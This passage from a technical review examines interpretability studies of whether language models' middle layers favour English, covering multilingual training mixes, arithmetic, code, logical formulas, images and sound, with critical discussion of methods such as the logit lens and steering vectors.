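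This goes further than decoding "flower" for "fleur", because April and September are not translations of each other. But the Japanese models were also trained on far more text in which "our country" means Japan, so the result may come from that learned association rather than from the language of the middle layers.

### Aya-23 and Chinese-LLaMA-2

Aya-23 is a better test of balanced training than BLOOM in one respect, because its middle layers decode into recognizable words. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* includes the English-to-Chinese example in which Japanese also appeared, and reports statistics for 54 translation tasks. The researchers added up each language's probability across the layers and compared the totals between models. Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama-3.1-8B in 8 of 13 languages, but English still had significantly higher probabilities than the others. They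 conclude that the results only partly support their hypothesis that a balanced model activates several languages instead of relying on English.

The target language of the translation mattered more than the source language. Across the models, being the target significantly changed the totals for 12 of the 13 languages, while being the source did so for only 7. Any comparison of internal languages between models therefore has to use the same target languages.

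The third model in the study was Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 with further training in Chinese and 20,000 extra tokens in its vocabulary. Most of its layers decoded mostly into Chinese, even when the word to translate was English. This shift was stronger than Zhong and colleagues found in most further-trained models. The tasks could explain some of the difference, since the answer here was always Chinese and the prompt contained several solved translations. This version had also been trained further on millions of Chinese instructions and responses.

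One part of the study seems to contradict the idea that the training mix matters, but it is weak evidence about which language a model's middle layers are closest to. The researchers compared which neurons were active for sentences that mixed two languages. French-based mixtures shared more active neurons with one another than Chinese-based mixtures did, even in Chinese-LLaMA-2. The researchers conclude that similarities between languages and scripts matter more than the training data. However, the differences averaged only 0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The design also favored French, because three of the five languages it was mixed with (English, Spanish and Italian) use the same alphabet. Chinese was mixed with the same five, and only Japanese shares many characters with it.

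Schut and colleagues counted the words that models routed through English and found fewer in models trained on more languages, which fits the rest of the Aya-23 results. But Aya-23's developers haven't published their training text, so outsiders can't verify that it is balanced.

### Models that differ only in their languages

Even if every developer published exact proportions, differences between released models would be hard to attribute to their training languages, because the models differ in other ways too. LLM-jp's vocabulary is about three times as large as Llama-2's, and it was trained on less than a sixth as much text. If whole-word tokens matter, as Wendler and colleagues suggested, a vocabulary with more Japanese words could make Japanese more prominent in the middle layers even if the training mix had no effect of its own.

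*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* removes most of these differences. The researchers trained five versions of a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. All of them used the same tokenizer, which the researchers had built from equal amounts of text in five languages. Only the mix changed:

| English | Each of French, German, Arabic and Chinese |
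|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 25% |

Each model trained on about 3.55 billion tokens, so the 90% model saw only about 89 million tokens of Arabic.

The researchers then trained a transcoder for each model and measured how multilingual its features were. For each feature $f$, they counted the text sequences that activated it and calculated the share $p_l(f)$ that were in language $l$. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

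$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. The researchers averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell toward the end. The model without English peaked at layers 5 and 6, as did the model with 20% English. The researchers call the 20% model English-dominant in this comparison, but English had no larger share of its training data than each of the other four languages. The model with 90% English is the real test of dominance, and its scores followed the same pattern.

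The pattern did not appear in a second set of models with only four layers, where every layer scored about the same. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain depth before it separates shared processing from language-specific processing. These smaller models also trained on simpler text (translated children's stories), so depth may not be the only reason.

This is the best evidence that a shared space can form without a dominant language. But it doesn't show that such a space is neutral, because the entropy score measures only whether languages use the same features. Shared features can still favor one language's words, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's multilingual features often favored English ones.

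The researchers tried to measure whether the models converge toward English. They report that features specific to other languages overlapped with those specific to English by 77% in the 20% model and 84% in the 90% model. These figures are hard to interpret because overlaps this high can't follow from the published definition. Under that definition, a feature is specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, so it can be specific to two languages only if exactly half come from each.

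The evidence is clearer that the mix affects how well the shared features work. The 90% model failed to complete the Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is", and its circuit lacked the group of features that links men and women. That group appeared in Arabic once the share of English was down to 50%. When the researchers artificially activated the missing features in the 90% model, it gave the right answer.

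English kept an advantage even in the balanced model, where it activated such features more strongly than the other languages did. The researchers partly attribute this to tokenization. Their tokenizer gave every language a fair share of the vocabulary, but it split Arabic words into an average of 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English. Since 89% of the Arabic pieces had no meaning of their own, the first layers had to reassemble the words. This part of English's advantage comes from how the tokenizer handles its words, not from how frequent English is in the training data, and it doesn't make English a pivot language.

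### A second language changes the English concepts

If models trained on different language mixes all develop a shared space, the concepts in it might also be the same. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 small models that shared an architecture, a tokenizer and a source of English text. Some learned only English, and the others also learned one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Dutch.

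The researchers compared where the models placed English concepts between two opposites, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. Two models can hold the same concepts in differently rotated spaces, so they first rotated one model's hidden states to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then measured the disagreement $m$ on 1,000 other concepts and 50 pairs of opposites, and subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting values:

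$$\Delta m = m(\text{English},\ \text{English + second language}) - \bar{m}_{\text{random}}$$

A positive result means the second language is associated with a larger difference than chance would produce. The average was positive in all 32 comparisons, and the differences were largest in the middle layers. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

The researchers compared the two models both with equal amounts of English, which gave the bilingual one twice as much training, and with equal amounts of training, which gave it half as much English. They found a difference in each comparison, so neither the extra training nor the reduced English can explain all the results. The models were very small and were trained on only about 50 to 100 million tokens in total, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

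The middle layers can therefore share features across languages and still depend on which languages the model learned. This is evidence against the strict language-neutral view, that every model arrives at the same concepts whatever it was trained on. It is compatible with a weaker view, that training languages can shape the middle layers' representations without making them closer to the words of any one of those languages.

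The evidence suggests that English is central in Llama because it was the most common training language. The small models formed a shared space without English or any other dominant language, and in released models, Chinese and Japanese took over some or all of the role that English has in Llama. But the evidence linking the training mix to the decoded language still comes from the released models. The Swallow and LLM-jp results also suggest that the order of training and the language of the answer matter, as well as the overall proportions of the training languages.

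Bayazit and colleagues tracked the decoded language during a model's training, which avoids comparing different models, but their different probes gave conflicting results about which language it is. A more direct test would apply the logit lens to the five models with controlled mixes, which are public, and check whether the middle layers move away from English as its share of the training data falls from 90% to 20%.

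## Arithmetic, code and logical notation

Llama-2 saw far more English than Chinese in training, which helps explain why its middle layers decode into English while it processes Chinese text. But a sum such as "5+3" isn't in any natural language. If English words also appear when a model processes sums, programs or logical formulas, English may have a role beyond translation. Wu and colleagues applied their semantic hub tests to all three, mainly with small Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. They also used vectors made from English words to steer the models on sums and programs, and the output often changed as they predicted.

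### Sums in digits and in words

For the similarity test, the researchers compared sums and products written in digits with expressions written in English. There were three kinds of pair:

| Pair | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
| Same value, different numbers | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "four plus three" | 1,247,836 |

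Exact translations had very similar hidden states, which is unsurprising because the input embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close together. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, which suggests that the model had computed 8 in both cases.

However, expressions with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size. The second number was always between 1 and 9, so any sum that equals 50 must start with a number between 41 and 49. A stricter test would compare "47+3" with "forty-five plus five" and "forty-five plus six". Those two phrases contain almost the same numbers, but only the first equals 50.

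For the continuation test, the researchers gave Llama-3 unfinished equations such as "4=1+" and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "3" and "three". The two were about equally probable until around layer 25 of 32, after which the numeral became more probable. English therefore doesn't clearly appear first in arithmetic, although it did when the same model processed Chinese text.

A tie in the early layers is weak evidence because both tokens may be undecodable there. It is stronger evidence in the middle layers, since people hardly ever write "4=1+three" and a layer that only predicted the next token should give "three" almost no probability.

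Wu and colleagues also plotted the hidden states for 100 unfinished equations on a two-dimensional map, and the paths passed through the region of the English number words on their way to the numerals. But they built the map from only 20 tokens, ten numerals and ten English words, so it couldn't show whether the paths also passed close to number words in other languages, such as the French "trois" or the Chinese "三".

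### Changing a number in an equation

In the steering experiment, the researchers tried to make the model continue "4=1+" with "2" instead of "3". They took English phrases with only one correct next number, such as "Eight equals to five plus", and saved the hidden state at the end of each. They used the difference between the states for "two" and "three" as a steering vector, which they added at the plus sign.

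A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the equation, as in "4=1+2+1". At the best strength, the model did this in over 90% of 846 equations.

The "2" is good evidence that the difference between two numbers has a similar direction in English phrases and in equations. Wu and colleagues also take the extra "+1" as a sign that the vector changed the model's reasoning. This is less convincing, because once the model has written "4=1+2", the text alone shows that 1 is missing. The researchers could check this by giving an unaltered model the text "4=1+2" and counting how often it continues with "+1".

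The vector also entered the model late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2. Layer 25 is about where the numeral starts to overtake the English word in Llama-3. The vector may therefore have changed which digit the model wrote without affecting how it calculated the answer.

### How models calculate

Decoding can show that a hidden state is close to "three", but not how the model got 3 from 4 and 1. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the neurons that do the calculation. They gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and English word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much each affected the answer, then kept those that ranked high in all three formats.

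In the 8-billion-parameter model, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were nearly enough for addition and subtraction when the researchers set all the other neurons in those layers to their average values. When they instead disabled only the shared neurons, performance fell quickly. Disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers then took problems that the model had solved when they were written as code or in words but got wrong when they were written in symbols. For each problem, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. They conclude that the formats use the same neurons and that most failures occur because those neurons are in the wrong state.

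However, the copied activations may already have contained the answer. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onward, and a probe could usually read the answer from the hidden state by layer 19 in all three formats. The experiment with disabled neurons is better evidence that the formats share part of the calculation.

These are the percentages of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right:

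| Model | Symbols | Python | English word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

All three models did best in Python. If they solved every problem by translating it into English, we might expect them to do better on the English version. But a word problem takes more work to interpret than Python code, so the result is only weak evidence against translation. Naganna and colleagues didn't include word problems in other languages.

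Other researchers have proposed that models represent numbers largely independently of words. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes numbers as points on a helix, with part of the representation repeating at regular intervals as the number grows. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that this account fits some models better than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 11 most periodic directions had 84% of the effect of changing all the directions they had found to control the answer. In Google's newer Gemma 4 12B, the figure was only 23%.

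They therefore studied all 22 of the directions that they had found to control the answer in Gemma. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and nine of the directions help determine the next digit. The other 13 are invisible to the logit lens if one looks only at how it ranks the ten digits. To find out what those 13 do, the researchers combined parts of three hidden states:

1. Start with a prompt whose answer is, for example, 31.
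2. Replace the nine visible directions with those from a prompt whose answer is 52.
3. Replace the 13 hidden directions with those from a prompt whose answer is 57.

The model wrote the equivalent of "57" in 69% of cases and "52" in only 4%. Both numbers start with 5, so the hidden directions must have contained information about the second digit before the model wrote the first. A logit lens reading of the digits would not have shown this information. But the researchers compared these directions only with the ten digit tokens, so the directions could still be close to the English word "seven" or the French "sept".

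Juan and colleagues also showed the model pictures of the same problems. When they applied directions learned from text to pictures, or the reverse, the directions had only 53% of their usual effect. Rotating and rescaling the directions to fit raised this to 91%. The model can therefore arrange numbers in the same way in two formats without using the same directions, so a steering vector that fails in another format doesn't prove that the two formats have nothing in common.

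Wu and colleagues doubt that natural language is a good format for calculation, because number words vary so much between languages. For example, the Danish word for 92, "tooghalvfems", combines two with four and a half times twenty.

### English words in Python programs

Python programs contain many English words, so it is less surprising that a model's hidden states decode into English when it processes them. But some of the decoded words don't belong in the program. In one example, Llama-2 was processing a program that compares all pairs of numbers in a list. Just before the check that the two positions differ, the most prominent decoded word was "except", which would fit an English description such as "every number except itself". Python also has an "except" keyword, but it is for handling errors and doesn't fit this program.

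To test this more systematically, Wu and colleagues used MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python programs. They first looked at the commas in lists such as "[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]". Across 6,923 commas, Llama-2's middle layers favored "and", while the last layers favored whatever came next in the program.

"And" was also more probable than "or" and "not". All three are Python keywords, so being a keyword can't explain the difference. But "and" is more common than the other two and often follows a comma in English prose. The model may have carried this pattern over from English without representing the list as "this and that".

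The researchers then looked at function calls. A Python function has a name for each of its arguments, such as "start" and "end" for "range", but calls usually contain only the values. For 540 arguments, Llama-2's early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name, and the last layers were closer to the actual value or expression. The model thus seems to represent what kind of argument has to come next before it represents the specific one.

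The English in this result is harder to interpret. Some of the functions were defined in the program itself, so the model could have copied the argument's name from earlier in the text. Programmers also tend to choose English names whatever their native language. A hidden state close to "start" could therefore reflect Python conventions as much as English.

The steering experiment used `range`, which accepts either one argument or two. Both `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` count from 0 to 4, but the second states the starting point. The researchers subtracted the unembedding row for "end" from the row for "start" and added the result at the opening bracket, at layer 17 of Llama-2. This turned up to 67% of 159 one-argument calls into the two-argument version. They left out Llama-3 because it usually writes the two-argument version already.

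The model wrote "0" rather than "start", so the vector can't have worked just by making the word "start" more likely. The model had to turn the idea of a starting point into the right number. This is good evidence that the later layers can use word meanings when the model writes code. But "start" is also the name of this argument in Python's documentation, so we can't tell whether the model relied on the English word or on what it had learned about Python.

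### Is there a pivot programming language?

A model that translates between programming languages might use one of them as an intermediate step instead of English. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu et al., 2025) investigated this with CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models translated short pieces of code between seven languages, including Java, Python and C++. At each layer, the researchers looked up the ten most probable tokens in an English dictionary and in lists of keywords for 22 programming languages.

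English words were the most common, followed by programming keywords. Their probabilities rose about halfway through the layers and declined once the correct token became the most probable. In one example, CodeLlama was translating a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. The decoded words included "interval", "range" and "until", none of which is a keyword in Java or Rust.

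However, many of the English words the researchers counted are also programming keywords, and in CodeLlama these became more common in the second half of the layers. An English dictionary is also much longer than any list of keywords, so a decoded token is more likely to match it by chance. The researchers didn't check the tokens against a dictionary of any other natural language.

Kargaran and colleagues also compared hidden states directly and found that C# was the closest to the other programming languages overall. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, dispute this kind of result. They point to two problems with raw cosine similarity:

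- **Narrow range of directions.** Hidden states in these models all point in roughly the same direction. Even random pairs of programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 in every layer of CodeLlama.
- **Program length.** Solutions to the same set of problems averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation between a language's average length and its similarity to English had a strength of 0.96.

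To correct for these, they subtracted the average hidden state and compared only programs of similar length. After these corrections, no programming language was central in all three models they tested. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were consistently the closest to English descriptions of programming problems, while Java, C, C++ and Go were the furthest away. Shared tokens don't explain this order, because Java shared the most tokens with the English descriptions.

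Diera and colleagues also tested how well each language's space works as a common space for comparing other languages. For example, they mapped the hidden states of two other languages into Ruby's space and checked whether solutions to the same problem ended up close together. Ruby and Python worked best for matching English descriptions to programs, but several languages did about equally well for matching programs to each other. They imposed these mappings themselves, so the test doesn't show that a model uses Ruby or Python this way when it writes code. English was the only natural language they included, so their results can't show whether code is closer to English than to French.

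### Sentences and logical formulas

Linguists write the meaning of a sentence as a logical formula showing who did what to whom. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the formula represents a selling event in which Eleanor is the agent, Evelyn the recipient and the cake the theme. Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states for such sentences with those for their formulas.

A sentence and its formula share words such as "Eleanor" and "cake", which could make their hidden states similar even if the model ignored the meaning. The researchers therefore took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the formula, so that Evelyn sold the cake to Eleanor instead of the reverse. The sentence's hidden state was still closer to that of the correct formula, even though both formulas contain the same words. The result also held when they shuffled the parts of the formula. BLOOM was the exception,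 doing little better than chance.

They then used the logit lens to find out whether the model represents a person's role before it writes the name. At first sight, it doesn't. Llama-3's hidden states were almost always closest to "agent", even when the next name was a recipient. The researchers suspected that the model has a general preference for the word "agent", so they subtracted each role's average probability at that layer:

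$$\text{adjusted}(r) = P(r \mid h) - \overline{P}(r)$$

Suppose the lens gives "agent" 5% and "recipient" 3% before a recipient's name, while their averages over all names are 6% and 1%. Subtracting the averages leaves "agent" at −1 percentage point and "recipient" at +2. With this correction, the right role always came first in Llama-3, but the pattern didn't appear in Llama-2.

This correction is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion. The corrected result shows that Llama-3's hidden states contain some information about roles, but it no longer shows that the role is the word they are closest to. Some of that information may come from the previous word. For example, in "The cake was sold by Eleanor", "by" already suggests that an agent comes next.

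The experiment also can't show that the model translates anything into English, because the sentences were already in English. A version with Chinese sentences would be more informative. The researchers didn't try to steer the roles, since the beginning of a sentence usually allows only one role to come next.

### A subspace for reasoning in any format

Wu and colleagues compared English with one other format at a time. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a part of the hidden state that encodes the same reasoning in every format. They chose 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor or inferring "the ground is wet" from "it rains" and "if it rains, the ground is wet". They wrote three examples of each concept in six formats: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps.

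They then ran the examples through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and averaged each concept's hidden states over all six forms. Averaging should keep what the forms have in common and remove most of what is specific to one of them. They then found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most.

A classifier trained to recognize the concepts in one form could often recognize them in another. It was right 33% to 60% of the time with the full hidden states and 53% to 72% with only the ten directions, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the forms share some information about the concept. The higher figures may be inflated because the researchers found the ten directions using the same concepts that the classifier had to recognize, but accuracy stayed above chance when they left out half of the concepts while finding the directions.

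The evidence that the models use these directions is much weaker. The researchers replaced parts of the hidden state for one form with the corresponding parts from another form of the same concept. They then measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same:

| What they replaced | Tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| Ten concept directions | 90–96% |
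| Ten directions with the most variation overall | 60–74% |
| The whole hidden state | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su argue that removing the concept directions does little damage because they mean the same thing in both forms. But removing random directions did even less damage, so a small effect doesn't show that a direction encodes reasoning. Removing the concept directions did change the predictions, though by less than removing directions specific to a form. A better test would be to insert the directions for a different concept and check whether the model reaches a different conclusion.

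The published statistics also have a problem, because in all five models the result for the concept directions lies outside its own 95% confidence interval. For GPT-2 XL, the result is 0.904 and the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.89.

When the researchers replaced the whole hidden state for mathematical notation with the one for English text, 65% to 73% of the top tokens stayed the same, compared with 16% to 22% for Python. They suggest that prose and mathematics both describe reasoning, while code gives instructions for carrying it out. However, the figure for Chinese text was only 27% to 50%, although it is also prose. The measure may depend largely on which tokens tend to follow each form. For instance, a line break could follow either an English sentence or a formula.

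### Would another language work as well?

The steering experiments show that English and the other formats share some directions, but they don't show that these directions are especially close to English. If the model had a neutral representation of numbers, French or Chinese phrases would produce much the same vector as English ones, and the English vector would still work in over 90% of cases.

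To show that the models favor English, researchers would have to find that vectors from other languages work less well than English ones. Wu and colleagues report no such comparison for arithmetic or code, only for steering the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. English vectors had no clear advantage in the sentiment tests over vectors from the language of the text.

Arithmetic would suit this test because digits appear in text of every language. Researchers could use the same 846 equations and make vectors from French phrases about "deux" and "trois" and Chinese ones about "二" and "三". They would need to scale the vectors to the same length and average over many phrases to reduce noise.

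Yuan and Su had Chinese and French versions of every problem, but they copied hidden states in only four directions: from English into Chinese, Python and mathematical notation, and from Python into mathematical notation. They could also have copied from Chinese into mathematical notation, which would have shown whether English has any advantage there.

The same test would be harder to interpret for code. Python programs and manuals use the word "start" rather than the French "début", so "start" would probably work better for steering "range" even in a model whose concepts favor no language. Researchers could reduce this problem by using programs whose functions and arguments have French names.

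## Images and sound

Unlike sums and programs, photographs and recordings don't reach a language model as text, so if a picture of a red square produces hidden states that decode to "red", the model must have connected the color with the word. Wu and colleagues found such connections in three models that handle images or sound as well as text, and they changed the answers of two of them using vectors made from English words. Their results show that the models represent pictures and sounds close to words with related meanings, but not whether the models favor English words over French or Chinese ones.

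### How images and sounds become vectors

LLaVA, one of the three models, combines two existing networks: CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, and Vicuna, a chat version of Llama-2. Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024), in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, describe how a small network called an adapter connects the two. LLaVA processes an image as follows:

1. It divides the image into a grid of square patches, 576 of them in the version that Wu and colleagues used.
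2. CLIP produces a vector for each patch, which also reflects the rest of the image.
3. The adapter converts each vector into one with as many entries as a text embedding.
4. The language model receives these vectors in one sequence with the embeddings of the words in the prompt.

If $v_i$ is CLIP's vector for patch $i$, $A$ is the adapter and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the embeddings of the text tokens, a prompt that starts with an image becomes

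$$x = [A(v_1), \dots, A(v_{576}),\ e_1, \dots, e_n]$$

The layers then process all these vectors in the same way, so each patch has a hidden state after every layer. Researchers can decode these hidden states with the logit lens.

LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. In the first, they kept the language model fixed and trained only the adapter, using the language model's predictions of captions for 558,000 images. The adapter therefore had to learn to produce vectors that the language model could already use. In the second, they trained the adapter and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions involving images. Over 99% of the training examples were in English.

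Meta's Chameleon model replaces each patch with the closest match from a fixed set of visual codes instead of using such an adapter. Each code is a token with its own embedding, like a word, and Meta trained the model on image and text tokens together.

SALMONN handles sound much as LLaVA handles images, using an adapter to connect its encoders to its language model. One encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Wu and colleagues couldn't match SALMONN's vectors to particular parts of a recording, so they analyzed each recording as a whole.

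### Captions and colors

The researchers first ran their similarity test on 1,000 photographs and captions. In both LLaVA and Chameleon, a photograph's hidden states were more similar to those of its own caption than to those of an unrelated caption.

Wu and colleagues stress that the training of these models didn't explicitly reward this similarity. However, OpenAI trained CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, to represent matching images and text similarly, which may explain part of LLaVA's result. Chameleon doesn't use CLIP, so its result is better evidence that the similarity can develop without being explicitly rewarded.

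They then applied the logit lens to individual patches. In both models, the nouns in a photograph's caption were more probable than those in an unrelated caption. A stricter test used labels for the object that fills most of a patch. In LLaVA, the right label was clearly more probable than a random one, but in Chameleon it was more probable at only one middle layer, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

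The simplest images were plain red, green, blue or black. At the best layers, the token closest to a patch's hidden state in LLaVA was the right color word in somewhat over 20% of cases, far above chance. But the question "What is the color in the image?" came before the image in the prompt, so the patches' hidden states could already contain information from the question. This could have made color words more likely, especially English ones.

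*Encoded but Unused* (2026) avoids this problem because the question comes after the image, where it can't affect the patches' hidden states. In one example, patches showing a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. English words can therefore appear without an English question before the image.

### Replacing one color with another

To test whether Chameleon uses such information, Wu and colleagues showed it images with two colors and tried to change one of them. Suppose an image contains red and blue. From some layer onward, they replaced the hidden state of every red patch with the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix:

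$$h_{\text{red patch}} \leftarrow u_{\text{green}} - u_{\text{red}}$$

They then asked which two colors were in the image, and the right answer was now "green" and "blue". The blue patches served as a control, because a vector that just made the model say "green" might also have displaced "blue". At the best starting layer, the model named both colors correctly in over 80% of 48 cases.

This is good evidence that Chameleon can use a vector made from a word as information about part of an image, but weaker evidence that it normally represents red patches with something similar to the word "red". The model might have treated the new vectors as the word "green" inserted into the prompt, and combined that word with the blue it still detected in the image.

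Wu and colleagues considered this objection and replied that the altered input is very different from a mixture of text and image, partly because every image Chameleon processes is complete and has a fixed size. This difference makes the success more surprising, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted the vectors. They also tried harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colors, but Chameleon couldn't answer these even with unaltered images.

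### Animal sounds

For sound, the researchers used ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" and "playing cello". On 1,000 clips, SALMONN's hidden states for a clip were more similar to those for its own label than to those for other labels. Under the logit lens, the words in a clip's label were also more probable than the words in an unrelated label.

The steering experiment used 1,000 animal sounds and the question "Is this animal a mammal?" For a dog, the researchers could add a multiple of $u_{\text{duck}} - u_{\text{dog}}$ to the hidden states at layer 13. They then measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No":

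$$P_{\text{mammal}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Strengthening the vector lowered this score for mammals steered toward other kinds of animal and raised it when the steering was in the opposite direction. A general push toward "No" can't explain both changes.

This is a better test of reasoning than the color experiment because the answer isn't the inserted word. Making "duck" more probable wouldn't produce "No" unless the model also used the fact that ducks aren't mammals. The Texas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues has the same advantage. But, as in the color experiment, inserting a word this way may work like adding it to the prompt. The researchers also didn't compare "duck" with the French "canard".

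### The missing comparison between languages

With Chinese text, Wu and colleagues could compare the next Chinese word with its English translation. The equivalent test for images would compare the word "red" with a token for a red patch. LLaVA has no such token because it takes in images but produces only text. SALMONN has the same limitation for sound, so the researchers left this test out.

Chameleon has image tokens, but comparing them with English words would show only whether the model favors English over image tokens, not whether it favors English over Chinese.

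Researchers could compare languages without image tokens by showing LLaVA pictures of flowers and measuring the probabilities of "flower" and "花" under the logit lens. The image should come before any text, so that the language of the question can't influence the result.

In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches in late layers often decoded to commas and small words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that the hidden states shared with text in general, the patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Counting English tokens without this correction would partly measure the model's tendency to produce common English words whatever the image shows.

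### Asking about images in other languages

*CLAIM* (2025) includes a case study of LLaVA-1.5 answering a non-English question. In the middle layers, image patches often decoded to English words for what they showed. The image also shifted the hidden state for "car" in the question toward "bus" at layer 21. This fits a space that lies closer to English, but a case study can't show how often English words or words from other languages appear.

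Hinck and colleagues studied the language of the answers instead. They gave LLaVA models 7,740 questions in fourteen languages, once with an image and once with a written description in its place. The image made the models answer in the wrong language more often, and they tended to reply in English. The share of answers in the right language fell by 6 to 14 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the set of questions, and by 43 to 53 points in the much smaller LLaVA-Gemma-2B.

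To find the cause, the researchers trained 14 versions with different components and training data. These are the effects of each change on the share of right-language answers when the prompt includes an image, in percentage points:

| Change | Questions in Chinese | Questions in German |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual language model instead of Vicuna | +17 | +7 |
| Image encoder trained without text instead of CLIP | −20 | −11 |
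| Training examples translated into the question's language | −16 | −37 |

*CLAIM* attributes the English in LLaVA's middle layers to the English captions used in training. Those captions don't seem to explain the English answers, because translating them made the problem worse and only replacing the language model helped. Poor machine translation may partly explain these results, so the captions could still matter.

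Hinck and colleagues suggest that bilingual language models place visual concepts farther from English. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with the logit lens, and they also showed that a model can answer in English for other reasons. They made a steering vector from "Describe this image in detail" in English and in the question's language, and added it about a third of the way through the layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the effect of the image from 8.5 to 3 points. The model may therefore represent the image in much the same way whichever language it answers in, and default to English when the signal for the output language is weak.

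### Chinese words for music and birdsong

The evidence for sound is more direct. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that feeds sound into a 48-layer language model. The clips and questions were in English, but the sound came before the question. Across 948 clips, 52.6% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese. No other language accounted for more than 4.3%.

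For a piece of music, the hidden states decoded to "music" and its equivalents in Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model holds concepts independent of language and that the lens shows whichever words are nearest. But English and Chinese were far more common than the other languages, so the concepts may still lie closer to some languages than to others. Chinese was probably so common because of the text Alibaba used to train the language model.

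Chinese tokens might also appear regardless of what a clip contains. To check this, the researchers measured how often the Chinese word for "music" ranked first, which was in 30% of music clips and 6% of other clips, so its ranking does depend on the sound. They made similar checks for Chinese words for birds, but such checks don't establish that most of the Chinese words were related to the clips.

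Speech in the clips may also make the share of English too high. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that the middle layers of several speech models contain the written form of the word being spoken, even though nobody trained the models to transcribe. A clip of English speech could therefore produce English words even in a model whose concepts don't favor English. A count limited to music, animal sounds and other clips without speech would be more informative.

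Fan and colleagues also tested whether the decoded words really came from the sound. They kept the question and its four possible answers the same, but replaced the clip with silence or with another clip of the same category. They then checked which answer the logit lens ranked highest at the sound positions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Layers | Original clip | Silence | Different clip |
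|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 38.0% | 31.8% |
| Middle | 40.0% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Late | 48.9% | 34.7% | 26.3% |

In the early layers, silence did almost as well as the original clip, which suggests that the lens favored some answers regardless of the sound. Without the silent version, the 41% could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already recognized the clip. In the middle layers, the original clip did clearly better than both replacements.

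The researchers also used activation patching on ten clips that the model answered correctly only when it could use the sound. Copying the middle-layer hidden states at the sound positions from a successful run restored the right answer for nine clips, while copying only the late-layer states restored it for none. This suggests that the model had used the sound before the last fifth of its layers. But the copied states contained everything the model had derived from the clip, so the result doesn't show that their closeness to English or Chinese words mattered.

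### How much comes from the language model?

An adapter that connects an image encoder to a language model could learn a new way of representing images, or learn to imitate what the language model already does with text. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested which happens by training adapters between three image encoders and three language models. They kept the encoders and language models fixed, so any resemblance between the representations of images and text had to rely on how the language models already represented text.

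They compared each patch with the hidden states of words in about three million English captions, instead of relying on the logit lens. For example, a patch from a building was closest to "stories" in a caption about a "building with many stories". GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fit the image. Across these nine combinations and six released models, at least one word fit for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

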